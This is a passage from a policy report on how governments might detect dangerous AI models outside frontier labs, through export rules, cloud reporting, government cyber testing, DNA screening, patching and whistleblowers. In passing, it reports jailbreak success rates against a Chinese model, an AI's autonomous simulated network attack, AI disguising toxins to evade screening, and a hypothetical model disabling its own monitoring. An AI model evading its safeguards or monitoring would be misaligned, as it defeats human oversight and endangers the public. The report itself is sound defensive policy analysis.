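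This kind of reporting would therefore work best for general models trained from scratch on rented chips, whether or not the developer releases them. It would miss most specialised and modified models. Evo 2, the largest biology model discussed above, took the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100 hours, well below the 7 million in the example. The United States has no general reporting duty like this. In 2023 President Biden ordered American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but that order has since been revoked.

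### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The nearest existing measure is an American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. In 2009 the Commerce Department decided that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent advanced chips in a third country even though it could not buy them.

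Sellers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's rating is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is about 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to

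12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

A cluster of 760 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would perform about 10^25 operations in a year, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The American rule therefore applies to fairly small clusters. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder to stay below the threshold by using several sites.

The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, and whether it applies depends on who the customer is rather than what the model can do. It would apply to High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent fund, if High-Flyer rented a thousand H100s in Europe, but not to a London trading firm renting the same chips. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says they "do not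 pose the same national security threat". A Chinese video platform could therefore rent a large cluster for its recommender, and the data centre would have to make sure that the company was not training a language model there.

Some export paperwork could still reveal an unlisted developer. Sellers need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the shipment. The Commerce Department would therefore receive a report if a New York trading firm installed H100s in Singapore, but not under this rule if the firm installed them in Texas.

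An earlier rule goes further for companies exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They must describe how the buyer checks its own customers and list remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. A government could apply similar checks to all large customers, but neither rule does.

### Government tests of released models

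Governments can test a public model without the developer's help. In the United States, this is the job of a Commerce Department center formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the center's priorities as demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

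CAISI has published tests of several Chinese models. The table compares their cyber skills with the best American results in the same comparisons.

| Model | Test | Score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CVE-Bench | 50.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32%, estimated from some of the tasks | 71% |
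| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones (simulated attack with 32 steps) | step 11 on average | step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | step 17 on average | step 28.5 |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro shows why independent tests are useful. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about two months behind American models, but CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. Some of these were private, so developers could not have trained their models on the questions.

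To calculate the lag, CAISI adapted a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities to a points scale. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 13 times V4 Pro's.

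Moonshot's Kimi K3 came closer to a dangerous capability. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders and was designed to have a way through. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

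The lag may be shrinking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

CAISI also tests how readily models comply with harmful requests. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 seems harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, though people who run it themselves can still get round its safeguards.

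### What these tests miss

The timing of test results matters for open-weight models because nobody can recall the weights once they are released. CAISI published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release. The results for K3 took a week and came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. That would have given software companies a few days' notice of an ability that was about to spread.

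Running the tests is cheap. Each attempt at the simulated attack may use up to 100 million tokens, so ten attempts at DeepSeek V4 Pro's highest price of $3.48 per million tokens would cost at most about $3,500. Employing experts to build realistic tests and interpret the results is the expensive part.

CAISI has concentrated on companies that were already well known. In December 2026, its news page on the NIST website included evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, but none from Meituan. Its tests are also more developed for cyberattacks than for biology. The published summary for GLM-5.2 covers how many sensitive biology questions the model refuses, which doesn't measure how much it could help someone make a weapon. The agency's guidance on measuring that help is still a draft, open for comment until February 2027.

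Even a good test may underestimate what other people can do with a model. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe a small, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched a much stronger OpenAI model after researchers found a better way to use extra computing when it answered. They also cite evidence that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A drug company or security firm may have such data that CAISI lacks. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

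Testing after release can cover general models and publicly released modifications of them. It could also cover specialised models if someone built the right tests. However, officials often don't know where a model is being used. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. It also warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how the models behave.

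### Do outside developers test their own models?

Z.ai, which is on the edge of the recognised group, set the best recent example. In August 2026 it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai worked with selected security partners during the delay and published the model's scores on two cyber tests. It then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking skills.

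Companies further from the frontier, such as Ubiquant and Meituan, publish much less, as do most developers of specialised biology models. A company that sells no models has even less reason to publish tests, since no customer will ask for them.

### Financial regulators

Regulators already inspect trading firms' algorithms. Since 2010, an American rule has required brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to set limits that block mistaken or excessive orders. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost about $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined it $12 million for inadequate controls.

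European rules go further. A firm that trades by algorithm must tell its regulator that it does so, test its algorithms before using them, review its controls every year, and be able to cancel all its orders at once.

A general model that could break into a power company's network would pass all of these checks if its trades were orderly. A market regulator also lacks the staff and the clear authority to test for such an ability. It could still help cheaply by adding a question to the forms firms already fill in, such as whether they have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations.

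### Regulators of platforms and machines

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to checking for a dangerous capability. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess every year whether their services and algorithms could harm elections, public health or children, and to pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can demand an explanation of how their recommender systems work, and approved researchers can apply for their internal data.

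These powers could uncover a recommender that was already manipulating European voters. They are less suited to finding out what the same recommender could do if its owner gave it a different goal, because the assessments cover the service as the platform runs it. These extra duties do not apply to a platform with few European users, such as Meituan. They would not apply to its language models either, unless the models were part of a very large platform or search engine.

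Machinery law deals mostly with injuries. A manufacturer selling an industrial robot in the EU must show that it won't crush, cut or burn people in normal use or foreseeable misuse. A new regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires outside assessment of some safety components that use machine learning, and requires manufacturers to protect safety software against tampering. These requirements would help against a hijacked robot, but they would not normally reveal that the language model inside it could plan an attack on a water supply.

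Vehicle regulators can act on a whole fleet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States over concerns that its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and most owners received the fix as a software update. If a faulty update made thousands of household robots dangerous, a regulator would want the same power. But the US vehicle safety agency acts on defects in road vehicles, often after crashes, and has no reason to test a car's software for knowledge of pathogens.

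### Screening DNA orders

Screening DNA orders can stop a design from a secret model as easily as one from a public model. The supplier's software divides each order into short stretches and compares them with known dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

Free screening software exists, so the main burden is the time staff spend checking matches, many of which turn out to be harmless. A screening duty would affect only DNA suppliers, who would have to screen, and their customers, who would have to answer questions. It would not apply to robot makers or trading firms.

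Screening has known weaknesses. A customer can split an order among several companies, none of which sees the whole sequence. Suppliers can reduce this problem by sharing information about suspicious orders, but customers may object to having their commercial designs shared. Some laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. Microsoft's team showed that AI tools can disguise known toxins, and a truly new design might resemble nothing in the database.

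Many companies screen voluntarily, but the American policy of November 2026 leaves out privately funded laboratories, which could still look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

DNA screening doesn't address poisons such as the ones MegaSyn designed. The closest equivalent for those is control of their ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to monitor certain chemicals that can be turned into weapons, and inspectors visit factories that make or use them. The convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including new ones, but its routine checks depend on lists of chemicals, so a chemist might be able to make a newly designed poison from ingredients that nobody monitors.

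### Repairing software before an attack

Software companies can protect themselves against a dangerous model they have never heard of by fixing the flaws it would exploit. AI is making this easier. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, the teams' AI systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

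A software fix protects only the people who install it. WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for two months earlier. Hospitals and factories often delay updates because they can break equipment needed every day. If AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack from months to hours, slow installation will become the main weakness.

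The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is meant to speed up this process. It requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. Most of its other requirements, including security updates throughout a product's support period, apply from December 2027. Compliance will cost manufacturers money, but the repairs also protect against ordinary criminals.

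Goemans and colleagues call this kind of preparation "societal resilience" and recommend it alongside rules for AI companies. It applies to all four routes to a dangerous system, because the defender doesn't need to know who trained the model or how. But the protection varies greatly by danger. Political manipulation can't be fixed with a software update, and defending a city against drones costs much more than patching a browser.

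### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Rules on reporting cyber incidents already apply to many companies that the AI laws do not cover. Public companies in the United States must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Financial companies in the EU must report major failures of their computer systems. These rules mostly concern harm to the reporting company's own systems or business. If a trading firm's model broke into a supplier's network, the supplier would be more likely than the trading firm to have to report it, perhaps without knowing that AI was responsible.

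A voluntary system could also collect reports of near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential service through which American pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes, usually without being punished for honest ones. It works partly because people in aviation know it exists and can recognise an unsafe event. Someone at a hedge fund, though, might see a model disable its own monitoring and take it for an ordinary bug.

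An employee could also go to the authorities. California's AI law protects certain staff at frontier developers, so it would not protect someone at a fund that had only modified an open-weight model. Older laws cover more people. New York protects employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice breaks no law. Britain also protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, subject to conditions on how they report it.

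Trading firms guard their secrets closely, and employees may not know that these exceptions exist. In 2023 the SEC fined D. E. Shaw, a large quantitative hedge fund, $10 million because its agreements discouraged staff from reporting possible wrongdoing to the agency. The SEC can pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of large penalties, but only for violations of the laws it enforces. An employee worried about a model's knowledge of pathogens would not qualify for such a reward and would have no obvious official to call. From January 2027, New York's new AI office could be the natural place for people in that state to report such concerns.

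Whistleblowing can cover any of the four routes at little public cost. But it works only if somebody inside the company recognises the danger, and staff who have never tested a model for dangerous capabilities may not.

### The cost of watching everyone

Checks that cover every industry would mostly affect companies whose AI is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 companies use enough computing power that they must report it, and that five of them have a worrying system. A screening process that flags 90% of those with a worrying system and 5% of the rest would flag about 254 companies, of which at most five would deserve attention. If each case took two specialists a month, the investigations would take about 42 person-years.

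Few people can test whether a model could help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and governments need the same people to examine OpenAI and Anthropic. If these specialists spend most of their time on weather models and advertising systems, the most capable models may get less scrutiny.

Trade secrets are a further problem, especially in finance. In 2015 the American derivatives regulator proposed that automated traders keep their source code available for inspection without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that the code was among their most valuable property, and the regulator withdrew the plan in 2020. The firms had reason to worry about whether regulators could keep the code secure. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the SEC, the American securities regulator, and traded on unpublished company results.

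These burdens depend heavily on what the government asks for. A company reveals much less by reporting a single figure for its computing use than by handing over source code, and officials would need to visit few harmless companies if they investigated only those that also reported training a general-purpose model. DNA screening and software repair avoid most of the problem because they don't involve inspecting AI companies. The objection is strongest against routine tests of every large model in every industry.

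### A secret model inside a trading firm

Suppose a New York trading firm trains a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it only internally and doesn't realise the AI laws apply. The table shows how much each check would help.

| Check | Could it reveal the model or limit the harm? | In place in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud providers | reveals very large computing use if the firm rents its chips | no general American duty |
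| Remote-access rule | only a record of shipments to certain countries | yes |
| Government testing after release | no, because there is no release | yes, for a few developers |
| Financial regulation | only if the model disrupts trading | yes |
| DNA screening | can block an order based on the model's designs | partly |
| Software repair | can block some attacks, but doesn't reveal the model | partly |
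| Incident reports | probably only after harm, and from the victim | partly |
| Whistleblowers | yes, if an employee recognises the danger | legal protection, but no obvious AI regulator to contact |

Only cloud reports and whistleblowers would give a government a good chance of learning about the model before it did any harm. They would also provide different information, since a cloud provider knows how many chips the firm uses and an employee may know what the model can do.

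The firm could avoid the cloud report by training on its own chips. If it modified an open-weight model instead, it would need so little computing power that even a rented cluster might go unnoticed. In both cases the government would probably depend on an employee to report the danger.
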